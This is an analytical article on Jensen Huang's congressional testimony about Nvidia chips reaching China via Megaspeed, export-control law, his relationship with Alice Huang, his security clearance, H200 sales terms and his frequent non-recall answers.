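Renting leaves the least physical trace, since the chip never moves. A customer in China can train a model remotely in a Malaysian data centre, and an inspector who counts the machines there will find them all in place. Detecting this requires knowing who the cloud company's customers are and who owns them, and the cloud company has that information, not Nvidia. In Hendrix's transcript of the Senate hearing, Scott lists these "remote access workarounds" alongside smuggling and third-country intermediaries.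 The US has restricted such rentals only since November 16, 2026, according to *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026).

Huang's denial that Megaspeed diverted chips to China does not rule out that it rented the chips' computing power to Chinese companies. The Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese group Alibaba reportedly rented computing power from it.

Huang's account of the supply chain is broadly right, and it supports his claim that he could not have known where every chip went. But it fits poorly with his confidence in 2025. If chips can be diverted at many points Nvidia cannot see, then seeing no diversion was never good evidence that none was happening. A seller who knows his goods are often diverted also has more reason to investigate a suspicious buyer.

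### What the law counts as knowledge

Whether Nvidia needed a licence to sell to Megaspeed depends partly on who owned Megaspeed. Nvidia could generally sell advanced AI chips to an ordinary buyer in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence. But since October 2023, US rules have required one if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in China, even if the chips are going elsewhere. Given Megaspeed's Chinese origins, the background checks that Huang could not describe would have helped Nvidia determine whether it legally needed a licence.

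If Nvidia shipped chips without a licence it needed, the Commerce Department could fine it without proving that anyone there knew of the violation. A federal appeals court accepted in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993) that the export rules allow civil penalties without proof of knowledge. Ignorance would not be a defence, though it might reduce the fine.

The position is different if Nvidia made a lawful sale and the buyer then sent the chips to China. The export rules forbid a company to sell or service controlled goods with "knowledge" that someone has broken the rules or is about to. Knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of facts he knows or "willful avoidance" of facts.

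Consciously disregarding a fact is different from avoiding it. Suppose a sales manager reads that a customer has ordered twice as many chips as its buildings can power, and approves the order anyway. He is consciously disregarding what he read. If he instead suspects a problem and tells his staff not to ask about the buildings, he is avoiding the fact. In both cases the government could treat him as having known about a diversion, even though nobody told him about it.

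The department's guidance explains when a seller has to start asking. A seller may normally accept what a customer says about how it will use the goods. That changes when a red flag appears. The guidance lists examples, among them:

- a buyer who is reluctant to discuss the end use of the goods
- a product that does not suit the buyer's business
- a customer with little business background
- a buyer who turns down routine installation or maintenance
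- vague delivery dates or an odd shipping route

In May 2025 the department added red flags specific to AI chips, including a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling or space to run the equipment. A seller who sees a red flag must look into it. The sale can go ahead if there is an innocent explanation. If doubt remains, the seller should hold back or take the matter to the department.

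On the public evidence, Megaspeed showed several of these signs. It had entered AI cloud computing only in 2023 and was soon buying on an enormous scale, reportedly more than its declared data centres could hold. Later it seemed unwilling to show Nvidia what was in some of its boxes. Nvidia can reply that it followed the guidance by visiting the sites and stopping sales when the answers were unsatisfactory. It also told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no, which would help its case considerably if true. The period after June 2025 would be the hardest to explain, because by then Nvidia had its own reasons for refusing to sell. If it did supply the chips that reached Megaspeed that November, it could hardly claim that it had seen no warning.

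Huang's personal ignorance does little to protect Nvidia. According to the guidance, the government can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, so Nvidia could be liable if one of its salespeople or lawyers knew that Megaspeed was diverting chips, even if Huang didn't. The guidance also tells companies to make sure that what their staff learn reaches senior officials who can evaluate it, and warns that failing to do so may itself count as "self-blinding".

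A criminal case against Huang himself would be far harder. Criminal export violations carry up to 20 years in prison, but the government must prove the defendant acted wilfully, which generally means he knew his conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors can sometimes use wilful blindness to prove that a defendant knew a fact. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so even recklessness is not enough.

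Mast's accusation of "willful blindness" does not meet that test. He reasoned that a chief executive can obtain any information in his company, so if Huang did not know, he must have chosen not to. But a busy executive can fail to learn something for many other reasons. Proof would require evidence such as a warning that Huang dismissed or an instruction to keep Megaspeed's problems from him, and no such evidence has become public. Huang's talks with Teter suggest that he was willing to hear about Megaspeed, which makes deliberate avoidance less likely, but they also mean that someone may have told him the facts directly.

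### Nvidia's compliance and the role of its general counsel

Huang told the committees that he believed Nvidia had followed the export laws. He said the company had not supplied restricted chips to any buyer that it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China", as quoted in Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Doesn’t Believe Chips Were Diverted* (2026). The word "believed" sets a lower standard than the law does. Huang's statement would be true of a company that had strong reasons to suspect a customer but kept shipping without ever concluding that the customer was guilty, and the Commerce Department could still penalise that company.

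He repeatedly referred the committees to Teter for the details. He testified that the general counsel was responsible for export compliance, checking customers and dealing with government agencies. Many companies give their chief lawyer these jobs, and the arrangement itself is not suspicious. It could help Huang in a criminal case, since an executive who tells his lawyers everything relevant and follows their advice in good faith is not usually acting wilfully. To use that defence, he would have to show what he told Teter and what Teter advised, but he had just testified that he did not recall the details of their conversations about Megaspeed. Nvidia would probably also have to disclose legal advice that it could otherwise keep confidential.

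Huang's reliance on Teter also exposed him to contradiction, and Mast said that Teter's interview the next day had supplied it.

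## His answers on Alice Huang, his devices and his security clearance

Apart from where Megaspeed's chips ended up, the committees wanted to know whether Chinese intelligence could have used Alice Huang, the company's former chief executive, to get information from Jensen Huang or leverage over him. The information might have included Nvidia's plans or what the president had told him. The leverage might have come from the threat of exposing an affair, if he was hiding one. Either could have happened without his meaning to help China, even if he sincerely believed she was not a spy.

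### His account of the relationship

Huang testified that he had a business relationship and an affair with Alice Huang, and that he regretted the affair. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he described their communication as "sporadic" from late 2023 until it stopped a few months before the interview. Those dates cover all contact, and he gave the Senate a shorter period for the affair itself.

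The first contact has an apparent business reason, since Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner at about that time. The later contact is harder to explain that way, because Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and Alice Huang left the company that August. By his account, they were still in touch well into 2026. The Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that some of their meetings took place in Beijing and Shanghai, where China's security services can watch a foreign visitor far more easily than in California.

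He denied that she had ever tried to use him. According to NPR, he said she had not lobbied him to oppose tighter export controls or to press the president to allow sales of H200 or Blackwell chips to China. He said she had not asked what he and the president talked about. He also said he had never asked her or her husband to introduce him to Chinese officials or to help Nvidia with Chinese regulators.

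If true, these answers count against the suspicion that China used her to influence US policy, although Huang had argued publicly for wider chip sales for years and hardly needed persuading. They are weaker evidence against spying, because someone collecting information on an executive can learn a good deal from ordinary conversation about his travel, colleagues and worries, without making any request he would remember as improper. His account is also hard to check, because he routinely deletes his messages and she has not given her own account.

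She did once bring him a business problem. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia CEO says suspected Chinese spy was able to reach his devices* reports his testimony that she contacted him after the Singapore authorities had questioned her. He then spoke to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, who, as Huang understood it, asked the US Commerce Department what had happened. Nothing in the transcript shows that the department intervened in Singapore's inquiry, and a chief executive might do the same for any large customer. Still, her problem reached Nvidia's top lawyer and apparently a US government department while she was under investigation. She was probably calling about her June 2025 interview with officials, in which case the call came at about the time Nvidia cut Megaspeed off.

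Moolenaar asked Huang whether he had ever thought that Alice Huang and Chinese intelligence could use the relationship as leverage, according to the Select Committee on the CCP. Huang said he had never felt that it could be a national security risk, and that the idea that she was a Chinese agent "never crossed my mind". When Mast asked what checks he had made on her, Huang first replied that he had met her, then said under further questioning that he did not recall.

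He also testified that the US government had never warned him about her. Officials had told the president of their suspicions in the fall of 2025, while Huang was still in contact with her. A warning then could have made a difference, but it would have come after the most awkward episode in his testimony, which took place in 2024.

### The devices in Shanghai

A questioner asked Jensen Huang whether Alice Huang had ever had unmonitored access to his electronic devices. "I do not believe so," he said. The questioner then asked whether he had ever fallen asleep in, or stepped out of, a room that contained his devices and that she could enter. He said yes, and that he believed it had happened in Shanghai in 2024.

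Huang said his devices included a smartphone and a personal computer, and that he kept non-public information about Nvidia's business on them. According to TMZ's *Alleged Transcript Reveals Alice Huang May Have Had 'Unmonitored Access'* (2026), he denied that they held information about his dealings with the US government or about export-control investigations. He said he typically took his personal devices to China.

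His first two answers can both be honest. He may have taken "access" to mean that she had used the devices, which he did not believe she had, while the second question asked only whether she had had the chance. But the first answer alone would have led the committees to think she had never had the chance.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee went beyond Jensen Huang's testimony in its summary on the night of the interview, stating as fact that Alice Huang had had "unmonitored access to his devices" at least once. Three days later, the committee wrote in its list of excerpts that she "could have had access", which is what he had said. By then the earlier version had spread. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance*, attributed it to lawmakers and applied it to his computer. The Jerusalem Post points out that nothing he said shows that Alice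 Huang picked up a device, opened it or read anything on it.

For Chinese intelligence to have gained anything, she would have had to unlock a device or find one open, read or copy something or install spyware, and then pass on the results. Modern phones and many laptops encrypt what they store, so a stranger would get very little from a locked one, but a companion may have seen the owner enter his passcode. Her earliest reported contact with the Ministry of State Security came after the Shanghai episode, so the opportunity in 2024 is more worrying if she already had links to the ministry then.

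Examining the devices could answer part of this. Huang has handed them over to Nvidia, and senators want experts to go through them. Traces of spyware would be strong evidence of a breach, but finding none would be weaker evidence that nothing happened, because capable spyware can remove its own traces and Huang may have replaced his phone since 2024. No examination is likely to show whether somebody simply read the screen.

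His habit of taking his own devices to China may be a bigger risk to Nvidia's secrets than the occasion in Shanghai. US counterintelligence officials have long advised business travellers to leave their usual phones and laptops at home, and to assume that someone may search their hotel room. A hotel employee working for the ministry would have had much the same chance to get at his devices as Alice Huang had, and might have had it on every trip.

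His answers about the devices do not contradict his opening statement, which covered only what he had given her and did not address what she might have taken.

### What he knew about his clearance

A security clearance is government permission to see classified information, and holders must report certain foreign contacts. If Huang had a clearance during the affair, he may have had to tell the government about Alice Huang.

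Stanciuc reports that when the committees asked Huang which clearance he held, he answered, "I'm not certain, sir." He was not familiar with the term TS/SCI (Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information), which covers some of the most closely guarded intelligence. He did not know which agency had cleared him, and he did not recall being briefed on his obligations or telling the government about his contact with Alice Huang.

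The committee's summary says that Huang "does not recall if he has an active security clearance", though he had held one at various points. In the transcript, when asked whether he had held an active clearance during the affair, he replied, "I believe so." The two answers are compatible because they concern different times. The second matters more for the reporting rules, which apply to people who hold a clearance at the time of the contact. The summary states as fact, not as his belief, that he held one during the affair. Its heading, "Does Not Recall if He Violated Terms of His Security Clearance", also goes beyond his answers. He said he did not recall making a report, and whether he broke the rules depends on what they required of him.

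Within days CNN reported, citing several sources, that the Energy Department had granted Huang a Q clearance in 2019 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has worked with Nvidia on supercomputers. A Q clearance is the department's highest level and can give access to nuclear weapons secrets. The Jerusalem Post's *Huang held clearance allowing him access to US nuclear secrets until 2026* summarises CNN's report that he held the clearance until at least March 2026 and that the government revoked it only recently. CNN's sources did not say why it was revoked.

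Other reports disagree about when his clearance ended. In late November, CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say* (2026) reported that he still had it after returning as chief executive. CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026) later reported that it had ended when he resigned on November 12 and that nobody had restored it by December 4. The later report is probably better informed. But if well-placed sources could get this wrong, Huang could honestly have been unsure on December 1 whether his clearance was active.

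It is harder to explain why he did not know the clearance's level or agency. The government requires people to sign a non-disclosure agreement and attend a security briefing before they see classified material. A busy executive could forget a briefing from 2019, but CNN noted that a Q clearance typically lasts five years, so he should have gone through the process again in 2024.

Someone with a Q clearance sees only what he needs for his work, so Huang did not necessarily know nuclear secrets. His clearance may have served mainly to get him into laboratories that use Nvidia's chips. *A Security Clearance, a CEO, and Unanswered Questions* (The Steady State and Cash, 2026) points out that the government decides separately whether to clear a person, whether to clear his company for classified work, and whether to show him a particular secret. Cash, a former CIA lawyer, wants Congress to ask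 which agency sponsored Huang's clearance and what duties justified it. Until someone answers those questions, the level of his clearance is a poor guide to what a foreign intelligence service could have learned from him.

### What clearance holders must report

Anyone applying for or renewing a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire, which asks about "close and/or continuing contact" with foreign nationals to whom the applicant has ties of affection, influence, common interest or obligation. Officials look harder at contacts from countries such as China. According to CNN, the government strongly encourages applicants to report a relationship even when they are unsure that it qualifies.

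The other duty lasts as long as the person holds the clearance. A Director of National Intelligence directive that took effect in 2017 requires cleared people to report a continuing association with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy. They must also report unofficial contact with anyone they know or suspect to be working for a foreign intelligence service. Huang says he had no such suspicion, but the rule on personal relationships applies regardless.

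A report lets the agency look into the other person and warn the clearance holder if it finds something. It also weakens a blackmailer, who can no longer threaten to tell the agency. Someone who fails to report can lose the clearance. A deliberately false answer on the questionnaire can be a crime under the false-statements law.

After the House interview, Mast told reporters that Huang had not known his clearance required him to disclose relationships with foreign nationals, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia's Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets* (2026). Two days later, Huang told the Senate he understood that he "did not have to disclose Alice in the form" and that his attorneys had advised him that "the forms were filled out properly", as quoted by Harrison Dupré.

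That wording could describe advice he received before he signed the form or a review his lawyers made after the scandal broke. Only advice he received before signing would show that he had considered the question at the time. The advice also depends on what he told the lawyers about the relationship, and he has not said. If he filled out a renewal form early in 2024, when Alice Huang may have been only a business acquaintance, leaving her out could have been correct. Omitting her would be much harder to defend on any form he filled out for his appointment to Trump's council of science advisers in March 2026. In either case, advice about a form does not settle whether he met the continuing duty.

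A report from Huang in 2024 could have led officials to examine Alice Huang much earlier. By March 2026 the administration would have learned less from one, since the president had already heard the suspicions about her, and the appointment went ahead anyway.

### Chinese intelligence and her reported husband

Moolenaar asked Huang whether, as head of a company with the world's most advanced technology, he was really unaware that the Ministry of State Security had an interest in it. "Not that I recall, sir," Huang replied. The Select Committee wrote in its caption that he had "no knowledge" of the ministry. That claim is broader than this answer, though it may rest on another part of the interview.

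According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, he also did not know of the FBI's public warnings about Chinese spying. In 2022 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told business leaders that the Chinese government was set on stealing their technology. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing secrets about the company's AI chips while secretly working with Chinese firms. It is hard to believe that the head of Nvidia had heard of neither, although he may never have connected such cases with people he knew.

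The Select Committee on the CCP adds that Huang did not know of the national security laws that it says "force every Chinese national to comply" with the Communist Party's demands. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law does require citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The ministry could use it to pressure someone like Alice Huang even if she never set out to spy, but her nationality is not evidence that she did.

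Alice Huang came up again much later in the day, when Khanna asked whether Jensen Huang knew she was married to Kang Wei, an investor. He said he believed she was married but did not know Kang, and according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee he could recall no details about her husband. Press reports say Kang has significant ties to the Chinese government. If those reports are right, a basic background check on the head of a customer worth billions of dollars might have turned up at least her husband's business interests.

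## His answers on sales to China and the Trump administration

The committees also wanted to know whether the affair had affected US policy. Moolenaar said on television in November that he was keen to learn how Alice Huang had "influenced Nvidia's philosophy" and, through it, US export controls (AsiaOne, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Jensen Huang denied that she had lobbied him. He said that he had dealt directly with senior Chinese officials, but that they had never asked him to oppose tighter controls or press Trump for H200 or Blackwell sales (Mollman, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*, 2026). He defended such sales on their merits, as he had for years.

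### The price of selling H200s

Trump's December 2025 decision was still in force at the time of the interview. It allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips, but not Blackwells, to vetted Chinese customers under licence, with the government taking a 25% cut. One condition was that American buyers had an adequate supply.

The payment had a precedent. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from shipping the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the controls on China. It later relented, and Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

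Huang testified that he negotiated the H200 payment directly with Trump. The president "started at 50 percent", Huang suggested 15%, and Trump settled on 25%, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. A 50% share would have made it "very difficult for us to make any profit", Huang said, as quoted in Raw Story's *'Do you have a memory disorder?'* (2026). He called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us" and estimated that the market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. He said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government allowed Blackwell sales on the same terms.

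Critics had objected to this kind of bargain since the H20 deal. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the Select Committee on China, said in 2025 that the government should not gamble with national security to raise revenue. A fee doesn't make a chip less useful to a foreign army, but the choice of chip, checks on customers and limits on quantity could reduce the danger. We learn little from Huang's account of the haggling about how officials weighed these measures. Tim Teter answered questions about the security conditions the next day (Gooding, 2026, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*).

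Files the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19 showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms. The committee said the buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies.

Far fewer chips may have reached China. Nvidia told investors in August that the Chinese government had "restricted" the sales. In the eleven days between Huang's resignation and his return, Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" H200s to China, although it had permission to ship them.

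### The argument over selling to China

Huang's answer on Blackwell chips went further than the policy. He said selling them to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which cites page 238 of the transcript.

In his written statement, Huang argued that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry and give competitors such as Huawei an opening to develop rival products. He also argued that if Chinese companies can buy American chips, they will build on American technology and come to depend on it. He accepted that national security should limit what Nvidia sells, but wrote that within those limits "America is stronger when US companies compete".

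He had made much the same case in October 2025. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) reports him saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, and that policies that hurt China can hurt the United States more. Nvidia stands to gain from this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. Software written for one company's chips is expensive to move to another's, so a country full of developers trained on Nvidia's tools would find it hard to switch.

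The main argument against Huang is that China will build its own chips whatever America does. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that the Chinese "are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another". That will take many years, and he thinks American chips would give China a big boost in the meantime. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Chinese AI developers compete with Anthropic.

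The two sides disagree mainly about whether American sales would slow China's chip industry. If they would, the United States might accept stronger Chinese AI now in return for influence later. Otherwise, it gives up its lead for nothing but revenue. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 favour Amodei's side, because a government that turns away chips it could buy is trying to avoid the dependence Huang is counting on. The restrictions also weaken the fear that American chips will immediately flood into China, at least while they last.

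The case for selling Blackwell chips is harder to make. A better chip might tie Chinese customers more closely to Nvidia, but it would also improve their AI more, including any military AI. Judging whether that tradeoff is worthwhile requires some knowledge of how China's armed forces use such chips, and Huang told the committees that he had none.

### Military use and model training

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang said repeatedly that he was not familiar with the military or national security uses of Nvidia's technology and would defer to the US government on them. He was not aware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips. The committee headed this part of its summary "Not Qualified to Make National Security Judgements for USA".

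The heading is harsh, but it identifies a real weakness in his position. In July 2025 Huang argued for wider sales by telling CNN that Washington need not worry about the Chinese military using American chips, because the military could not rely on a supply that the US might cut off. Under oath, he said he did not know enough to make a judgement about military use.

His deference to the government would be more persuasive if it hadn't licensed sales to two companies that its own defence department lists as military. Both companies run enormous civilian businesses, and the listing doesn't prove that the People's Liberation Army uses any particular chip, but it does mean that the committees need answers from the Commerce Department at least as much as from Huang.

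The committees also asked whether Nvidia was helping China to train AI models on Blackwell chips. Huang did not know, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's list of excerpts. He might well not know which Chinese developers were renting Blackwells from a cloud company in Malaysia, but he could more easily find out whether Nvidia's own engineers were giving Chinese developers technical help.

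### Selling to a company involved in genocide

One questioner asked Huang about a hypothetical customer involved in a genocide. According to the Select Committee on the CCP, he said he would still sell the customer chips if the sale were legal. The committee concluded that he had no concern for human rights.

In January 2021 the US government declared that China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region, and it has put several Chinese surveillance companies on its trade blacklist over abuses there. Many sales of the kind the questioner described would therefore already need a licence. The hypothetical question concerns customers the government has missed or decided not to restrict.

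Huang's answer fits his general position that the government sets the rules and Nvidia follows them. That position is defensible. A chip company has no intelligence service and is badly placed to investigate atrocities, and few people would want its chief executive running a private foreign policy. But in the hypothetical, the seller already knows what the customer is doing, so Nvidia would not need to investigate anything, and the law would not oblige it to sell. The committee's conclusion still goes too far, because someone can care about human rights and believe, rightly or wrongly, that enforcing them is the state's job.

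Leaving everything to the law is also hard to defend because Huang works hard to change it. A company that lobbies for looser rules can't treat them as somebody else's moral judgement, since it helped to shape them. Huang did tell the committees that the country needs strong licensing rules for advanced chips and has to combat smuggling, and Moolenaar and Mast can quote that when Congress takes up their bills.

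### The ballroom gift

Nvidia gave $25 million towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. About a month later, on December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Meeks pressed Huang on the timing, and Huang said the gift and the decision were unrelated, according to NPR.

Huang acknowledged that the White House had asked for the money. He did not know who had made the request, but said it wasn't Trump or, to his knowledge, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He said the administration named no figure but "presented options of what other people have done", and Nvidia's board decided on $25 million.

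Meeks understandably raised the order of events, which is compatible with a trade. The administration controlled Nvidia's access to a huge market, asked the company for money, received it and soon afterwards opened the market. Even if nobody mentioned chips, Nvidia had an obvious reason not to refuse the request.

It is also compatible with Huang's denial. Months before the gift, Trump had already let Nvidia resume H20 sales in return for a share of the revenue, so he was moving towards wider sales anyway. Other donors had given too, and most of them were presumably not seeking permission to export H200s. It would also be odd for Trump to sell the approval for $25 million and then demand half the proceeds from the chips. At roughly $30,000 each, the 580,000 H200s that the government later licensed would sell for about $17 billion, so each percentage point of the government's share would be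 worth about seven times the gift. For Nvidia, though, $25 million would have been a very cheap way to keep the president friendly.

Timing alone would do little to prove a crime. Federal bribery law requires corrupt intent to influence an official act, although the money may go to someone other than the official. A lesser offence covers rewards given to an official because of an official act, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers* (1999) that the government must link the gift to a particular act. No prosecutor has alleged either crime, and a Justice Department official said on the eve of the interview that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

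Huang can say why Nvidia gave the money, but if he doesn't know who asked for it, he can't say what that person hoped to get or told Trump. The useful evidence would be the request, the board's papers on the donation and the dates of his talks with Trump about the H200. If he was negotiating percentages in the same weeks that the board was choosing an amount, his claim that the donation was "unrelated" would be much harder to believe.

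### Private calls and deleted messages

Trump and Lutnick were Huang's two main contacts in the administration. "Whenever he calls I'm at his service," Huang said of the president. He said that before the Megaspeed affair became public in October 2026, he and Trump had spoken a handful of times over a year, generally by phone. They rarely texted and never emailed. He had met Lutnick about as often.

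A handful of calls can still amount to unusual access. Trump also invited Huang aboard Air Force One for a trip to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *House Democrats Demand Answers from Trump on NVIDIA* (2026). That flight would give them more time to talk than several phone calls.

Huang told the committees that he does not routinely keep messages and had changed the settings for some of them. Asked whether he had deleted messages with Trump, he said, "I don't recall," and he gave the same answer about Lutnick. Meeks thought it likely that the deleted texts included some with the president, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). That is a reasonable inference, since someone who regularly deletes his messages would have to make an exception to keep those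 with Trump.

No general law requires a private citizen to save his texts. The duty usually begins when he can expect a lawsuit or an investigation, so the timing of Huang's deletions matters. The Select Committee on China had been investigating Nvidia's sales since April 2025, which gave him reason to keep any messages about export controls. An old habit of deleting everything is still better for him than a burst of deletions in November 2026 would be. He promised to preserve his messages with Trump and senior officials from then on. Lutnick or his department may still have earlier messages, because federal law requires government departments to keep records of official business.

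Huang's phone calls with Trump probably leave a bigger gap in the record than their texts. Other Nvidia employees usually attended Huang's meetings with the president, but when Trump phoned, Huang generally left wherever he was to take the call alone. That is ordinary courtesy towards a president, and perhaps sensible security, but it means there may be no other witness on Nvidia's side and no written record. Huang did not recall Alice Huang ever being with him when he communicated with Trump.

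He had also spoken to Trump between the committees' request and the interview. He said they did not discuss his testimony. He resigned and was reinstated during that period, so they had other matters to discuss.

The White House emailed Huang's lawyers about the testimony. One of them, Joshua Levy, told the committees that the email, from the White House Counsel's Office, offered "guidance" but no instruction to withhold anything. It asked Huang to consider how public disclosure might affect foreign policy or national security. Meeks called it a "thinly veiled" attempt to limit what Huang would say. Politico reported, according to Cameron's summary, that Trump did not plan to claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal discussions confidential. The email may have made Huang more careful, but without a claim of privilege it gave him no legal ground for refusing to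 describe his talks with Trump. It also can't explain what he said he had forgotten.

### The call from Vance

Huang testified that the assurances Nvidia's board received before reinstating him began with a phone call from Vice President Vance, who offered to have the administration speak to the directors. Huang relayed the offer.

So the offer reached the board through the man who stood to gain most from it. The directors had good reason to hear from the government directly, since it knew things about Alice Huang that they did not. But the administration was hardly neutral, because it had known of the suspicions about her since at least May 2026 without warning Huang, and it would look better if he turned out to be no risk.

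On the day of the reinstatement, Trump told CNBC that "we've done a very thorough investigation", according to *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Meeks said Huang had confirmed under oath that nobody from the administration ever contacted him or Nvidia's staff. Presumably this means contact as part of an investigation, because Vance had phoned him. Intelligence agencies can look into someone without his knowledge, so Huang's answer doesn't prove that there was no inquiry, but it makes "very thorough" hard to accept. Investigators would have struggled to rule out a risk without asking Huang about his devices in Shanghai.

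Nothing in his testimony suggests that he promised the administration anything in return. But he now owes his position partly to a president with whom he negotiates over export licences. The two may soon have more to negotiate, since on the day of the interview the New York Post quoted Trump as saying he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia.

### A company that depends on one man

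Khanna asked why the president had needed to step in at all, and what Huang could do now so that a future president would not fear the collapse of the AI industry if Huang left again. Huang has about 60 direct reports and no named successor.

"I bring something special to the company," Huang replied. He said he was the longest-serving chief executive in the technology business and carried much of its history and many of its relationships with him. He said Nvidia prefers to develop a pool of possible successors so the board can choose whoever has the right skills when the time comes.

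That is a reasonable method for a planned retirement. Naming an heir years ahead can drive away the other candidates, and nobody knows what sort of company Nvidia will be in ten years. But the method works less well in an emergency like the one Nvidia had just had. The board had its pool of candidates in November and still took Huang back after eleven days. This is an imperfect test because the White House was pressing the board to take him back, but the candidates evidently did not reassure Trump. Three days after the interview, he said that without Huang "I don't believe you have much of a company", the Associated Press reported.

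Khanna's question concerns security as well as management. If Nvidia can't do without Huang, a foreign intelligence service has more to gain by compromising him, and the government has more reason to ignore an attempt. A credible deputy would reduce both problems, and Nvidia could appoint one without waiting for Congress.

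## What he did not know or recall, and what other evidence shows

The House Foreign Affairs Committee counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in Jensen Huang's answers on December 1. Those 260 phrases average about one per page of the 253-page transcript, or one every two and a half to three minutes of the 11-to-12-hour interview.

The committee did not say how many questions he faced, so the count cannot show what share he failed to answer. If the questioners averaged five questions a page, they asked about 1,265, and he used one of the two phrases in reply to roughly a fifth. At ten a page, the share would be about a tenth. Repeated questions may also inflate the count, because the questioners kept returning to some subjects and a witness who didn't know an answer the first time would probably not know it later that day.

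In other ways the figure may be too low. It covers two exact phrases, so it presumably leaves out his answer about his security clearance, "I'm not certain, sir", and the many answers that, as Fortune noted, he qualified with "to my knowledge" or "believe so".

### Four kinds of non-answer

What he failed to answer is more informative than how often. His non-answers fall into four groups:

- He said his memory had failed. Asked whether he was unaware that China's Ministry of State Security had an interest in Nvidia's technology, he replied, "Not that I recall, sir."
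- He did not know facts about his own company, such as whether Nvidia was helping China to train AI models on Blackwell chips.
- He deferred to somebody else. On the military uses of Nvidia's chips, he left the judgement to the US government.
- He gave an answer that changed when a questioner pressed him. Mast asked whether he had had affairs since 2023 with any foreign national other than Alice Huang, since a foreign power could use one for blackmail. "I don't believe so," Huang said. When Mast objected, this became "I have not."

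The House Foreign Affairs Committee's list of excerpts describes that last exchange as a denial of any other extramarital affairs since 2023. Such a denial would conflict with the New York Times' November report of an affair with a Nvidia executive. In Fortune's account, the question covered only foreign nationals, so his answer would not necessarily conflict with the report.

Nvidia can give the committees most of the company facts Huang did not know in writing. The people he deferred to can answer for themselves, as Tim Teter did the next day. When Huang said he did not remember something, his answer is the hardest to check, because it takes a document or another witness to show what he once knew.

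### Why he may have answered this way

The argument that Huang was evasive depends on how uneven his memory was. He recalled that Trump had opened the bargaining over H200 sales at 50% and that he himself had suggested 15%. He remembered first meeting Alice Huang at an event in Southeast Asia in late 2023, and he described a meeting with her at a Beijing hotel in May 2026, where they had "a short celebration" of "a new phase of her life". But he could not recall the details of his talks with his general counsel about her company.

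But ordinary memory is similarly uneven. Most people would remember negotiating with a president better than a conversation about compliance. Huang also eventually described the room in Shanghai where he left his devices, which is surely the first thing he would have claimed to forget if he were trying to hide whatever might hurt him.

Legal caution explains the style of his answers better than their content. Lawyers tell witnesses not to guess, and a confident mistake under oath is more dangerous than an honest "I don't know". (A dishonest "I do not recall" can be a crime, but is hard to prove.) That advice would explain his hedging on matters he must have known about. When asked whether he had reviewed any materials about Megaspeed, he said he didn't believe so. That answer provoked the question about a "memory disorder", which his lawyer called inappropriate. A witness would normally know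 whether he had read up on a company before a day of questions about it. But the same advice helps both an honest witness and one with something to hide, so we can't tell from his caution which he was.

Delegation must explain much of what Huang did not know or recall, including Megaspeed's subsidiaries and exact chip orders. It does not explain his answers about his own clearance or deleted messages, which nobody was handling for him, or about problems that colleagues brought to him personally.

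Huang had offered the fourth explanation, a poor memory, more than a month before the espionage allegation, so he can hardly have invented it in response. In a September 2026 interview with the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein, he said he could not remember his own address. Klein refused to believe him, and Huang replied that his wife would back him up. He also described panicking at a petrol pump a few years earlier because he had to enter his ZIP code. But people forget numbers they seldom use far more easily than they forget events, so forgetting a ZIP code is very weak evidence that someone would also forget a lawyer's advice to stop selling to a friend's company.

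Caution and delegation could probably explain most of the 260 phrases. Evasion remains a serious possibility on the few subjects he was personally involved in, where the useful evidence comes from other people. Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, gave similar answers when government lawyers questioned him for their antitrust case in 1998. Those answers hurt him mainly because the lawyers had emails he had written or received on subjects he said he did not recall. Huang's habit of deleting messages makes his answers harder to check in this way, which gives Teter's testimony more weight.

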